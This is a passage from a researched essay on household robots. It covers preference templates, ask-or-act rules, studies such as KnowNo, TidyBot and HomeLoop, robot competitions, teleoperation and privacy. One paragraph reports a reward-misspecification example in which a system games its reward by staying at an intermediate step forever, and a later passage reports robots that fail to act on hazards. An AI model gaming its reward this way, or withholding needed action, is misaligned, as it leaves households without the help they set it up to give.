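All of these methods still require writing something down. The template below separates what the household has decided from what somebody has assumed. The entries are invented. One set is for a family like the Swiss one, and the other is for a robot with an arm.

| Part | Vacuum the ground floor | Put the toys away |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No visible crumbs or dust by dinner | Nobody trips over a toy in the hall or on the stairs |
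| Limits | No runs while anyone is asleep; stop when anyone presses the button | Throw nothing away; don't take apart anything a child has built |
| Defaults | Run once a day while the family is out; skip the bathroom | Put loose toys in the nearest basket |
| Who may change them | Either parent may change a default; both must agree to change a limit | Parents choose the baskets; the child decides about buildings |
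| Still unknown | Whether neighbors hear the robot; whether the bathroom is ever dry enough | How long a half-finished tower may stay |

The goal should describe a result, not a step toward it such as minutes of running or a full battery. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much harm a small reward for an intermediate step can do. In its example, reaching the real goal earns 20 times as much as the intermediate step, but the system must then wait a long time before it can earn anything more, so it scores best by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a vacuum rewarded slightly for being charged could score best by never leaving its dock.

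A limit differs from a penalty because no gain can outweigh it. If the noise penalty is 0.3 and a designer later adds a bonus of 0.3 for cheap electricity at night, the night run is again worth 0.95 against 0.90, and the robot goes back to work while the parents sleep. A limit prevents that, but too many limits can leave the robot no time to run. In a home with a baby who naps and a parent who works nights, "never while anyone is asleep" might rule out most of the day. Only things the household would refuse whatever the benefit belong in that row. The rest should be defaults, which apply until someone changes them and can be based on what most households turn out to want.

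Naming who may change each part matters because someone always has to decide what an incomplete contract doesn't cover. If the template doesn't name that person, whoever has the app will decide.

The last row lists the unknowns, where the robot or its designer can only guess. It should be long at first. Each sheet needs a date, the robot model and a note of who lived in the home, since an objective is reliable only for the circumstances its author had in mind. A new baby, a new robot or a move would be reason to review the sheet. If the Swiss family had filled one in before the first night, "can we sleep through it?" would have belonged under the unknowns, and by morning it would have moved to the limits.

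## Deciding when the robot should ask, infer or hold back

The robot will meet things the household's template doesn't cover, however carefully people fill it in. A robot that uses an arm to tidy the living room may find a sheet of paper on the floor with crayon on it. It can follow a default, such as putting paper in the recycling. It can infer from past behavior, or from how people have arranged the home, that drawings belong in a drawer. It can ask somebody, or leave the paper where it is.

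### A rule for one object

A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{ask}}$$

where *p* is the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, *C*ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ is the cost of a wrong guess, and *C*ₐₛₖ is the cost of interrupting someone.

In an invented example, a robot is 90% sure that a piece of paper is rubbish, but it could be a drawing that a child wants. Recycling a wanted drawing would cause 60 minutes of trouble, so recycling the paper would cause an expected 0.10 × 60, or six minutes. Leaving it would cause two minutes of trouble, because somebody would have to pick it up and clean underneath. A question would cause only one, so the robot should ask.

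Small changes lead to a different choice. If the only parent at home is on a call and a question would take five minutes, the robot should leave the paper alone. If the family has already kept a dozen similar drawings, the chance of a bad mistake may fall to 1%, an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, and the robot should act without asking. A designer can also make mistakes less serious. If the robot puts doubtful paper in a tray, a wrong guess leads to perhaps a minute of searching. The expected loss is then 0.1 minutes plus the chore of emptying the tray, so a question is hardly worth anyone's time.

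The rule assumes that people always answer correctly. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops that assumption for a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair, such as squeezing harder or lifting differently. In its example, a robot that diagnoses 40% of failures correctly has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two options break even at 59%. That point would be 70% with perfect answers, but the example's numbers imply that 5% of answers are wrong and 15% don't help the robot. Reducing the penalty for the question itself raises the break-even point from 59% to 82%, and if that penalty is large enough, the robot should never ask. The choice depends on the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that guesses badly should ask even about something an expert would find obvious.

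Whether a robot should ask also depends on how recently it last asked. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks once its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Uncertainty runs from 0, when the robot is certain, to 1, when every goal seems equally likely. A robot that is 90% sure of one goal out of four, with the rest evenly split, scores about 0.31, so it would stay quiet until the threshold fell below that. This spaces questions out but doesn't account for how much a mistake would matter, so the robot would treat a sock and a drawing alike.

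### Forty objects in one run

Now suppose there are forty objects on the floor. Each time the robot guesses where one belongs, it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each mistake leaves someone searching for 12 minutes. A guess therefore wastes 1.2 minutes on average, slightly more than the minute it takes to answer a question, so under the rule the robot asks about every object. The family would spend 40 minutes answering questions to avoid an average of 48 minutes of searching, and most people would switch the robot off long before the last question.

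The problem comes from assessing the burden of each question separately. Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time, with 48 seconds spent stopping and resuming a task and only 12 spent answering.

| How the robot asks | Interruptions per run | Questions per run | Minutes on the first day | Minutes over 30 daily runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About each object separately | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,200 |
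| About all the objects at once | 1 | 40 | 8.8 | 264 |
| About five kinds of object at once | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 54 |
| The same, but it remembers the answers | 1, first run only | 5, first run only | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Grouping objects and remembering answers cut 20 hours of questions to less than two minutes. The last two rows are optimistic, though, because they assume that one answer, such as "bricks go in the red box", applies to every object of that kind. The last row also assumes that nothing changes for a month.

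Saving questions for later adds a burden that the table doesn't show, because people have to remember what they were doing. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured this burden in *EgoAsk* with 18 people who put away everyday objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. The participants wore smart glasses that showed the system what they were handling. In one round they decided what to tell the robot, in another the robot asked questions afterward, and in a third it asked while they tidied. They rated the burden of each round from 1 to 7.

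| | User decides what to say | Robot asks afterward | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Total workload was about the same in all three rounds, and the differences in interruption could be due to chance. Most participants preferred questions during the task, but they were holding the object at the time, and each round had only five objects with at most three questions about each. Someone who is cooking while the robot tidies another room isn't handling the objects, so a few grouped questions after dinner are probably better.

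### What people put up with at home

Schneiders and colleagues report that Danish owners who wanted never to see or hear their robot hid its dock under a couch or bed and timed its runs for when they were out. When the pandemic kept people at home, the robots ran less often or annoyed them more.

Yet most of these households also wanted to monitor the robot. One owner had chosen a model because its app showed what the robot was doing, but admitted having no clear use for this. Another had bought a cheap mower with no connection and watched it through Wi-Fi cameras pointed at the lawn. People evidently mind information much less when they look for it themselves. A robot could therefore leave its less urgent questions in the app, where the owner will probably find them.

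The advance notice that Schneiders and colleagues propose is a compromise between asking and acting, since the robot goes ahead unless somebody objects. If the robot's plan is right nine times out of ten, people need to respond to only one notice in ten, whereas they would have to answer every question. But silence may not mean agreement, because the phone may be in another room, and in many homes only the person with the app would get the notice. Advance notice is therefore much better suited to a cleaning run than to throwing away a drawing.

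The best recent evidence on timing comes from a robot that gave families reminders, which interrupt people in much the same way as questions do. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) planned the reminders with ten families, then left a wheeled robot with a screen in eight of their homes for about four days.

Families rarely wanted a reminder at an exact time. They gave a time range, a place, the person it was for, and what had to be going on, such as two children doing homework together. They kept the time ranges short to avoid irrelevant reminders, but not so short that the robot might miss the chance to give one. They also cared about how long a situation should last before the robot spoke, how often it could repeat a reminder, and how many times a day it could give one. The robot drove to the place, took a picture, and checked it for people or relevant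 objects. If it found any, a larger AI model judged whether the moment was right.

Of the 77 reminders the robot gave outside conversations, it started 49 because of what it saw, and users found the other 28 by checking the screen. One parent described two grumpy children arguing over their homework when the robot came over and suggested that they work in different places. Families generally preferred the robot to start reminders itself, and one boy pointed out that he would never have gone looking for reminders he didn't want to hear.

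Some reminders came at the wrong time or went to the wrong person. A boy got a warning about screen time while reading a book with a friend, and a girl got a reminder meant for her mother. In another home, a closed door led the robot to misjudge how messy the playroom was. The families were fairly relaxed about such errors, and the boy thought his was funny. They were more frustrated when the robot failed without alerting them. In four homes, it didn't dock properly and its battery ran out unnoticed, although the families could have helped with very little effort if it had asked.

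The 77 reminders given to eight families over four days come to about 2.4 per family per day. People who tolerate that many reminders may not tolerate forty questions, and some of their goodwill probably came from the robot's novelty. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-week trial that included reminders, and its ten families were also relieved to hand over some of the reminding. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether people still listen to the reminders after two months.

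### Turning a few examples into a rule

A robot can group its questions only if it can apply a few answers to many objects. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for this. A user might tell the robot that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and that dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The model summarizes these examples as "light-colored clothes in the drawer, dark-colored clothes in the closet" and uses that rule to place navy socks, which the user had not mentioned.

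Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, with two examples for each storage place. The last column below shows the results applied to the forty objects.

| What the model had to go on | New objects in the right place | Misplaced out of forty |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% | 22 |
| Examples, without summing them up | 78.5% | 9 |
| Examples and its own rule | 91.2% | 4 |
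| A rule written by a person | 97.5% | 1 |

A real robot put away 85% of objects, taking 15 to 20 seconds for each. Whenever the robot located an object, the model chose a suitable place for the category the camera software reported. The failures were mostly capability gaps, in which the robot overlooked objects, misidentified them, or failed to pick them up or put them down.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

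TidyBot does not ask anything after it has its examples. KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model scores how likely each option is to be right.
3. The system drops every option that scores below a threshold.
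4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, both may still be candidates after the third step, in which case the robot asks which one to use.

To find the threshold, people mark the right action in 400 example situations. The system then sets the threshold so that the right action would have stayed on the list in, say, 85% of them, plus a small margin for chance variation in the examples. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that gives a guarantee even when the model's scores are unreliable. With a worse model, more options stay on the list and the robot asks more often. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, people answer faithfully, and the robot can see and do what the plan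 requires.

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods for a simulated person whose tastes it only partly knew. KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask for help, planned correctly in 76% of trials with a target success rate of 75%, compared with 41% for a robot that never asked. But KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method needed help in every trial to do as well. In an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks and the simpler method in 81%.

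KnowNo does reduce the number of questions, but a household would still get one nearly every time it used the robot. It also aims for a success rate, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a doughnut in the wrong bin. A designer applying the ask-or-act rule would need stricter thresholds for dangerous actions.

KnowNo asks about actions the model has already generated. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether a model's questions could draw out preferences that people would not have written down. The 388 participants spent up to five minutes explaining which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered GPT-4's open or yes-or-no questions or judged cases it had generated. GPT-4 then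 predicted each person's decisions in new cases.

Asking people questions led to better predictions than having them write a paragraph in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though some of the differences could have been due to chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less. Five minutes of such questions during a home robot's setup would probably reveal many expectations that people have but haven't mentioned, but few that they haven't yet discovered themselves.

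### Tests of personalized household robots since 2025

These three methods date from 2023 and mostly deal with a single session. Newer studies follow simulated people over several days or test whether a robot does nothing when it should.

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten people in five homes. Once an hour from nine in the morning, the robot had to work out what help a person needed, and it could first ask about the person's general aim or the specific task. Robots that could ask usually did better than one that always guessed. The version that asked most often was accurate, but others trained to judge when to ask came close with fewer questions. A version that was only prompted to choose between asking and acting asked often without a matching gain in accuracy.

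He and colleagues score this trade-off as

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, the same as one that is right 90% of the time but asks at every second step (0.90 / 1.5). Whether a family would see them as equal depends on what the mistakes are and when the questions come, which the score does not account for.

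*Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) includes 150 borderline trials, where several actions would be reasonable or none would. In some, no available block completes an equation, so the robot should wait. A robot that responded to changes in the scene picked something up in 23% of the borderline trials, compared with 50% for a version that responded to an explicit request and 40% for one that responded to an implicit request. A request for help seems to make a robot more likely to act even when no action fits.

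Too much restraint also causes failures. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of household help and safety, robots stepped in wrongly more often than they failed to step in, but one model, Gemma, often failed to act when it should have. When there is a hazard, doing nothing can be the most harmful of the four options.

Other tests involve ownership. *PersONAL* (2025) has over 2,000 tasks in more than 30 realistic simulated homes, in which a robot must find a particular person's belongings. The robot is given a description of who owns what, so it doesn't have to guess or ask, but the systems tested still did far worse than people. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, lists similar tests in which a robot must find one user's object among lookalikes or plan everyday activities around preferences. Almost all of this work uses simulated homes, and often simulated people who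 answer whenever the robot asks, so it provides little evidence of how a tired parent would respond.

### Would good defaults be enough?

One objection to having the robot ask and learn is that common-sense rules already suit the average home. For instance, the robot could avoid cleaning at night without having to ask.

For many other choices, households differ too much for one default to suit them all. Sorting by common sense put fewer than half of TidyBot's objects in the right place, though Wu and colleagues had deliberately varied the preferences, so the problem is probably smaller than this figure implies. Li and colleagues found that disagreement among their participants averaged 0.77 bits per question, where 1 bit is an even split. That is roughly the disagreement on a question that divides people 77 to 23, where a default that suited the majority would be wrong for nearly a quarter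 of people.

Behavior that works in one home may also fail in the next. In *HomeLoop*, Gemma succeeded at 60% of tasks in the main house but 42% in ten others. The drop was similar for hazards (71% to 47%) and requests (67% to 40%). Better models will narrow such gaps, but a robot can't use common sense to work out which of two identical mugs belongs to the father.

### Answers that people don't live by

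People also give answers that don't match what they do. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Predictions on that subject were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information about the person. The Atlanta households gave a similar kind of answer when they colored in their whole floor plans.

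It helps to ask about concrete cases. For email addresses, asking people to judge invented examples was the only method that clearly improved on knowing nothing. A home robot could hold up a piece of paper and ask "Shall I recycle this?" instead of asking for a policy on paper. It could also treat the answer as evidence and revise its conclusion if someone keeps taking drawings back out of the recycling. Behavior isn't a perfect guide either, since people may leave a mistake alone because correcting it is too much trouble.

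### Preferences that change

An answer the robot remembers can quickly go out of date. During the four-day reminder study, five of the eight families didn't keep to their usual schedule. One ate dinner on the patio for several nights, so the robot could hardly remind anyone there to put their phone away. In another, the daughter fell ill and practiced the violin less.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software assistants remember when users want them to ask, confirm or simply act. Four simulated users gave feedback in 99 sessions over four months, and events changed each user's preferences five times. Memory systems that searched past conversations did no better than no memory at all. One that kept notes in files chose more accurately, but it also applied preferences to situations they didn't fit. A household robot with the same fault might learn to leave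 a child's tower standing and then fail to clear a stack of dirty plates.

Five changes in four months is about one every three and a half weeks, so a robot could ask again after each change without bothering people much. But robots have trouble noticing changes. Until memory systems get better at this, a robot could review its rules whenever the family reviews its template, and check any rule that someone has corrected twice.

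### What the robot has to record

A robot that remembers preferences has to store information about the people who live with it, and cameras add the privacy problems that owners of robot vacuums have already had. EgoAsk sent video from the user's point of view to a server and stored who owned what and how they used it. The reminder robot first checked each picture locally and sent only some to an outside AI model. It also had a privacy mode, which one father used during the day because he worked from home with sensitive client information. Two families still worried that a small child might undress in front of it.

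A robot can be less useful when it sees less of the home. In *HomeLoop*, two models were tested without the house's cameras, and both failed a task with a false doorbell, even though the robot still had its own camera.

However, a robot can delete the pictures and still keep what it learned from them. TidyBot only has to remember a sentence about putting a user's clothes in drawers and closets, and the user can read, correct or delete that sentence. Xu and colleagues also suggest running the AI models on equipment the family or the researchers control, which is becoming practical as open models improve. But even a short list of rules can reveal private information. One example schedule from the reminder study includes a boy's morning medicine, and anyone who can open the robot's list of reminders can read it.

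## Testing general-purpose robots in real homes

Most of what researchers know about robots in real homes comes from vacuums, which touch little besides the floor, while a robot with arms can touch nearly everything. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two humanoids from the American company Figure tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. The robots hung up clothes, put away headphones, took out the trash, made the bed and closed a book, which in a real home someone might have left open to keep their page.

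### How far the vacuum evidence carries over

A robot that handles objects has more ways to finish a task than a robot vacuum does, so an instruction leaves more unspecified. If six objects lie on a living-room floor and each could reasonably go in any of four places, the robot can clear the floor in 4⁶, or 4,096, ways, and the family may like only a few of them. The robot also handles more things that somebody cares about. If every object has a 2% chance of having an unstated rule, a robot that moves 40 objects will encounter at least one such rule in 55% of its runs (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A vacuum that bumps into three objects would encounter one in 6%.

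But people can also tell such a robot more. A robot that understands speech could have gone back for the crumbs that a Swiss participant pointed out to a Roomba. Many preferences should therefore no longer be blocked. Unspoken and undiscovered preferences remain, and there are probably more of them, because nobody has yet lived with a laundry-folding robot long enough to find out what they dislike about it.

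The vacuum studies' findings about people probably carry over to general-purpose robots better than their findings about homes. Adding an arm to a robot doesn't help owners predict how they will use it, or give a say to the partner who doesn't have the app. But the raised sofas and missing thresholds were due to the shape of a vacuum, and a humanoid has other limits. The gap between wardrobe and bed in most Chinese homes can be as narrow as 60 centimeters, according to *机器人进家门？价格不能超过冰箱* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site ifeng.

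### A man who steered his own robot

The most detailed home trial of a robot with an arm had one participant, Henry Evans, then 62. He has quadriplegia and cannot speak after a stroke, but he can turn his head and click a mouse button with his thumb. *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-day trial at his house with Stretch, a wheeled robot with a single arm. A motion sensor on Evans's head turned his movements into commands, and he clicked to choose whether they drove the robot, moved the arm or worked the gripper.

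Evans completed all 17 tasks the researchers set, 13 of them without a *reset*, an error so serious that a researcher had to put the robot or the room back in order. Every day he used the robot to pull a blanket below his knees, wipe his face with a tissue and throw the tissue away. This took him about 16 and a half minutes on the first day and just under nine on the last, a drop of 47%.

Padmanabha and colleagues counted finished tasks and asked Evans what he thought of each one, and the two measures differed. His median rating was 6 out of 7 for ease of use but 4, or neutral, for whether the task took a reasonable time. He still wanted the robot for some jobs, above all for scratching itches. He said, "I would be happy to have it stand next to me all day".

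A person with an itch knows exactly where and how hard to scratch, but would struggle to put it into words. Evans didn't have to, because he steered the robot himself. The researchers suggest that jobs such as wiping his face or moving his blanket may benefit from limited autonomy for the same reason. Steering does take extra time and concentration.

The robot also received steering commands that Evans had not meant to give. It moved when he had a spasm, when he looked around the room without switching it to idle, and when the sensor's readings drifted, which he could not notice until the robot moved.

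For picking things up, the researchers added a form of help that grows with the robot's confidence about which object he wants:

$$u = u_h + \alpha u_a, \qquad \alpha = P_1 - P_2, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + 5d}$$

Here *u* is the motion, *u*ₕ is Evans's command and *u*ₐ is the robot's correction. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the scores of the nearest and second-nearest objects, and *d* is an object's distance from the gripper. Suppose a cup is 0.1 meters away and a bottle is 0.5 meters away. Their scores are 0.67 and 0.29, so *α* is 0.38 and the robot helps noticeably. If the second object is instead another cup at 0.12 meters, *α* falls to 0.04 and the robot barely helps. The robot therefore helps less when it can't tell which cup Evans wants, and it never has to interrupt him with a question. However, distance doesn't show what he wants done with the object.

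The help cut the time to fetch a can from about ten feet away by 70%, and Evans still felt in control. It saved only one second when he cleared away two cups, but he knocked a cup over when he did the task without it.

Evans had already taken part in many robot studies, and the researchers had chosen most of the tasks from that earlier work. For some tasks, they also supplied special tools and made changes to the home. On the sixth day, Evans could choose the tasks himself. He had the robot open a drawer and fetch tape, bring a bottle, wipe a table and open the fridge, and his rating of the mental effort went up again. Researchers who test only the tasks on their own list can easily miss how much harder it is to use the robot for tasks people choose themselves.

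*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports a second trial, which lasted 12 days and used a sleeve that reads muscle signals. Over time, its single user also completed repeated tasks faster and with less effort, and found the system more usable. The study again measured success by both task completion and the user's own opinion. In both trials the user also spoke for the household, so neither study can show what happens when others in the home want something else.

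### Meals, and feeling safe

Studies of feeding robots usually count mouthfuls. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), nine people without disabilities tested a robot in roughly 2,000 feedings, in which it scooped up food and brought it to the mouth. A man with a motor impairment then used it at home for three days and completed 70 feedings without an anomaly, which isn't a success rate because it leaves out any feedings that went wrong. Participants with motor impairments were generally positive about the robot's comfort and safety.

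Someone eating with friends may want a feeding robot to wait while they finish a sentence, but may not realize this until the robot interrupts them. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) criticizes the field for concentrating on how robots pick up and deliver food, mostly in laboratories. It describes two exceptions. One team tested a feeding robot in homes, offices and cafeterias, where a user's wishes about timing and attention are likely to differ. Another system, FEAST, lets users say or type what they would like and uses a language model to change the robot's routine accordingly, though it can only act on wishes that the user has noticed.

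Hobbit, a European robot that researchers tried with older adults in their own homes, was meant mainly to give users a "feeling of safety and being supported", according to *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023), a review of 20 projects. It was also meant to help them stay confident that they could manage things themselves. The robot's jobs included detecting emergencies, keeping the floor clear, carrying small items, finding objects and giving reminders.

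These goals can conflict with the robot's jobs. A robot that picks up every dropped item prevents falls, but a person who used to pick things up themselves may come to feel less capable. The robot would still look successful from a log of objects picked up, so researchers have to ask the person how capable they feel, preferably more than once, since confidence changes slowly.

### Learned models in homes they have never seen

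The newest robots run on models that learn movements from large numbers of examples. In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5 as a model with "open-world generalization", meaning that it should also work in places that were not in its training data. *Z-1* (2026) lists π0.7, its 2026 successor, as "steerable". A robot with both qualities can finish a task in an unfamiliar kitchen and do it the way people want.

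In September 2026, Figure announced a test of its robots in 30 homes that it had not used for training. The robots tried to tidy the living room, fold towels and make the bed, and they completed about 56% of whole tasks, according to *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026) in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*. That is impressive for unfamiliar homes. But if a family asks for three such chores and the results are independent, the robot finishes all three only about 18% of the time (0.56³).

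The 56% is the share of tasks the robot finished, but a living room can count as tidy even when the remote control is in a drawer where nobody will look for it. When a robot fails 44% of the time, a family will mostly notice the failures, and complaints about where it puts things will come later. A household's list of complaints may well get longer as the robot improves, because failures to finish tasks hide gaps in the robot's instructions.

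Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, expects a turning point when a robot can do about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from a simple spoken or typed instruction. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), he thinks this could take two to three years, or ten at most. He said success rates are close to 100% in controlled settings but can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change.

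Several Chinese companies plan to gain experience in hotels first. Hotels are a sensible place for robots to learn to handle sheets, but they give staff one standard for how every bed should look. Few families have written down how they want their beds made, so a robot trained in hotels may handle bedding well without having learned which pillow belongs to whom.

### What a competition rewards

In August 2026 the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing, included a household event for the first time. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that 38 teams competed in a smart apartment for up to 300 points: 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. Partway through, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then carry on. Teams lost points when a robot hit something, dropped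 something or crossed a boundary.

The ifeng opinion column says that robots scratched a wardrobe and a washing machine, and that one pulled off a door handle. No other report confirms this. Tao wrote the column on the first day of the event, so he could not have covered all of it. Beijing News Radio's *走入家庭场景机器人大赛* (2026), published the day after the event ended, called the robots' movements steady and fluid, with room to improve in very complex surroundings. Both descriptions could be accurate, since 38 teams took part and a robot can move smoothly and still scrape a wardrobe. But the column's one sentence about damage is not enough evidence to estimate how often such robots break things.

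The scoring is better documented and in some ways more worrying. If a person steps in, the whole run counts as remote control and earns half the points. Suppose a team expects 240 points and sees its robot heading for the wardrobe. The team would lose 120 points by stepping in, so it scores better by letting the robot carry on unless the collision would lose it more than that. A referee could presumably still stop a dangerous run. Halving the points makes sense for measuring autonomy, but a family would much rather have a robot that calls for help before it reaches the wardrobe.

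A Beijing official told Xinhua that many of the games' rules should develop into technical standards, and CCTV News's *叠衣服做家务 人形机器人开启赛前冲刺训练* (2026) predicts that data from the household event will inform standards for domestic robots. Nobody lives in the apartment used for the event, so no resident can say whether a shirt belongs in the wardrobe. A standard based on this event would cover collisions and dropped objects well but omit most of what this kind of robot has to learn from a household.

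### NEO and its rivals in late 2026

NEO, the $20,000 robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the best-known humanoid for private buyers. Customers can also subscribe for $499 a month, and the deposit is $200 (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). The ifeng column reports 10,000 orders in five days in October 2025.

In July 2026 Mielnik still expected NEO to be in American homes by the end of the year, but by late September, according to the column, the delivery schedule had stretched into the first quarter of 2027. Most buyers of the robot, which Компьютерра described as on sale in October, may therefore not have received it yet.

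NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. At first, human operators will do much of the work. According to the ifeng column, the product page is vague about this "expert mode". The column also repeats an online claim that a 1X employee takes over when NEO meets an unfamiliar chore, and can see the customer's living room while doing so. A buyer would want to know whether the operator needs permission each time, and which rooms and hours the owner can put off limits.

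Rivals are not obviously ahead. According to the same column, Elon Musk admitted early in the year that none of Tesla's Optimus robots was doing useful work yet. A start-up led by Shen Yanan, a co-founder of the carmaker Li Auto, plans to put its first 2,000 robots into homes in 2027.

The Chinese company X Square sells three-hour home cleaning visits for 149 yuan, in which a human cleaner comes with a robot and an engineer. 梁 (2026), in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, explains that the fee pays for the cleaner's work, while the robot does whatever tasks it can. It sometimes puts slippers in the kitchen or pauses while wiping a table. The robot stays off unless the customer agrees to its use.

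In April, a month before the service started, X Square's chief executive, Wang Qian, said that staff would hardly be needed on site. 赵 (2026), in *对话自变量CEO王潜*, quotes him as expecting just a cleaner and a robot, with a remote operator as backup. An engineer now comes along too, which shows why it is useful to check what actually arrives at the home.

### The person at the other end

Wang describes a robot that signals when it can't do something, lets a remote operator solve the problem, and then takes over again. Besides steering, the operator contributes knowledge of household norms. 梁 gives the example of a robot that has learned the motion of wiping a table but not why it should first push back a plate near the edge. Any operator would push the plate back without instructions, because people who have lived in homes know thousands of such norms.

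Operators bring norms from other people's homes. An operator knows that slippers don't go in the kitchen, but not whose mug is whose. An operator on the next shift may fold the towels differently. If the robot doesn't record what the operator did and why, the household will need the same operator next time to get the same result.

Good operators also hide the robot's limitations. If a robot finishes 56% of tasks alone and operators rescue nine out of ten of the rest, the family sees a success rate of about 96%. If the company later cuts back on operators to save money, the family will soon notice the failures that operators had been fixing for months.

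Companies have a reason to keep operators at first, because every takeover gives them a training example. According to the ifeng column, customers pay for the robot while collecting data for its maker. The model will pick up some of the operators' common sense this way, but averaged over many operators and homes. That average will work well enough for plates but much less well for mugs.

Many people dislike the idea of an operator. The column cites a survey by the consultancy Altman Solon in which about half of more than 1,000 American consumers were uneasy about a humanoid at home, mainly because of physical danger and being watched. In a Japanese survey of 4,890 people, 80% would give their health data to medical institutions, but only 40 to 50% would give it to robot companies. The testers of iRobot's vacuums had accepted the camera but were upset about who saw the pictures, whereas an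 operator sees the home live and can also open drawers.

The usual privacy advice doesn't solve this. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics center in Shenzhen, told the *People's Daily* that robots should process what they see locally where possible and collect only what a task requires. That works for a robot acting on its own, but a remote operator needs images sent from the home. X Square says it masks identifying details in its images. Masking a face barely affects an operator's work, but masking a sheet of paper because it might be a bank statement also prevents the operator from seeing that it is a child's drawing.

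It would be better if the robot asked someone at home first, and called an operator only if nobody answered and the household had allowed it. X Square's rule is all or nothing, so a family that wants help with the laundry but doesn't want a stranger operating the robot in the bedroom needs finer control. Families should be able to exclude certain rooms and hours, turn off recording, and see afterward who took over and why. *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a commentary in the *People's Daily*, also calls for a one-touch shutdown, and for informed consent from relatives or guardians when a robot keeps older people or children company.

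### An acceptance procedure

A household, or a researcher working with one, can increase a robot's autonomy in stages. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends such "evaluation ladders" for care robots, along with measures of burden, recovery, maintainability and long-term reliability. The stages below are an untested proposal for a robot with arms.

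| Stage | What the robot may do | Who is there | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks on a written list, with nothing sharp, hot, fragile or irreplaceable | An adult in the same room | Two weeks |
| 2 | Any task the household asks for, in rooms it has opened to the robot | An adult elsewhere in the home | Two weeks |
| 3 | Tasks that went well in stage 2 | Nobody | Two months |

Before the first stage, the household fills in its template of goals and limits and photographs the rooms, and everyone who lives there gets a say. A remote operator needs separate permission at every stage, which is denied by default.

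The third and last stage is the longest because of the novelty effect. Vacuum owners took about two months to settle into a routine, and owners of a robot that does more will probably need longer, so the whole trial should last at least three months. Time spent in the earlier stages should not count toward the third. By the third stage, people have stopped watching the robot for fun, and they will see what it's like to come home to the work it has done. An interview after a year would cover chores that depend on the season or on visitors.

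Three months is long enough to learn about preferences but too short to show that serious accidents are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs end in a serious accident, a household would need 299 runs without one, because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299. At two runs a day, that takes about five months. Ten households could pool their runs and finish in 15 days, but the result would be an average across their homes, and the rate in a home with a toddler and a glass table may be very different.

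The log should contain each request in the person's own words, what the robot moved, every takeover and its reason, and every time somebody stopped the robot or undid its work. The minutes that people spend preparing, supervising and rescuing it belong there too. Accidents go on the incident form. For a sample of tasks, someone should also record whether the robot finished and, separately, whether the household was content. With invented numbers for 50 tasks:

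| | Household content | Household not content |
|---|---|---|
| Robot finished | 26 | 9 |
| Robot did not finish | 10 | 5 |

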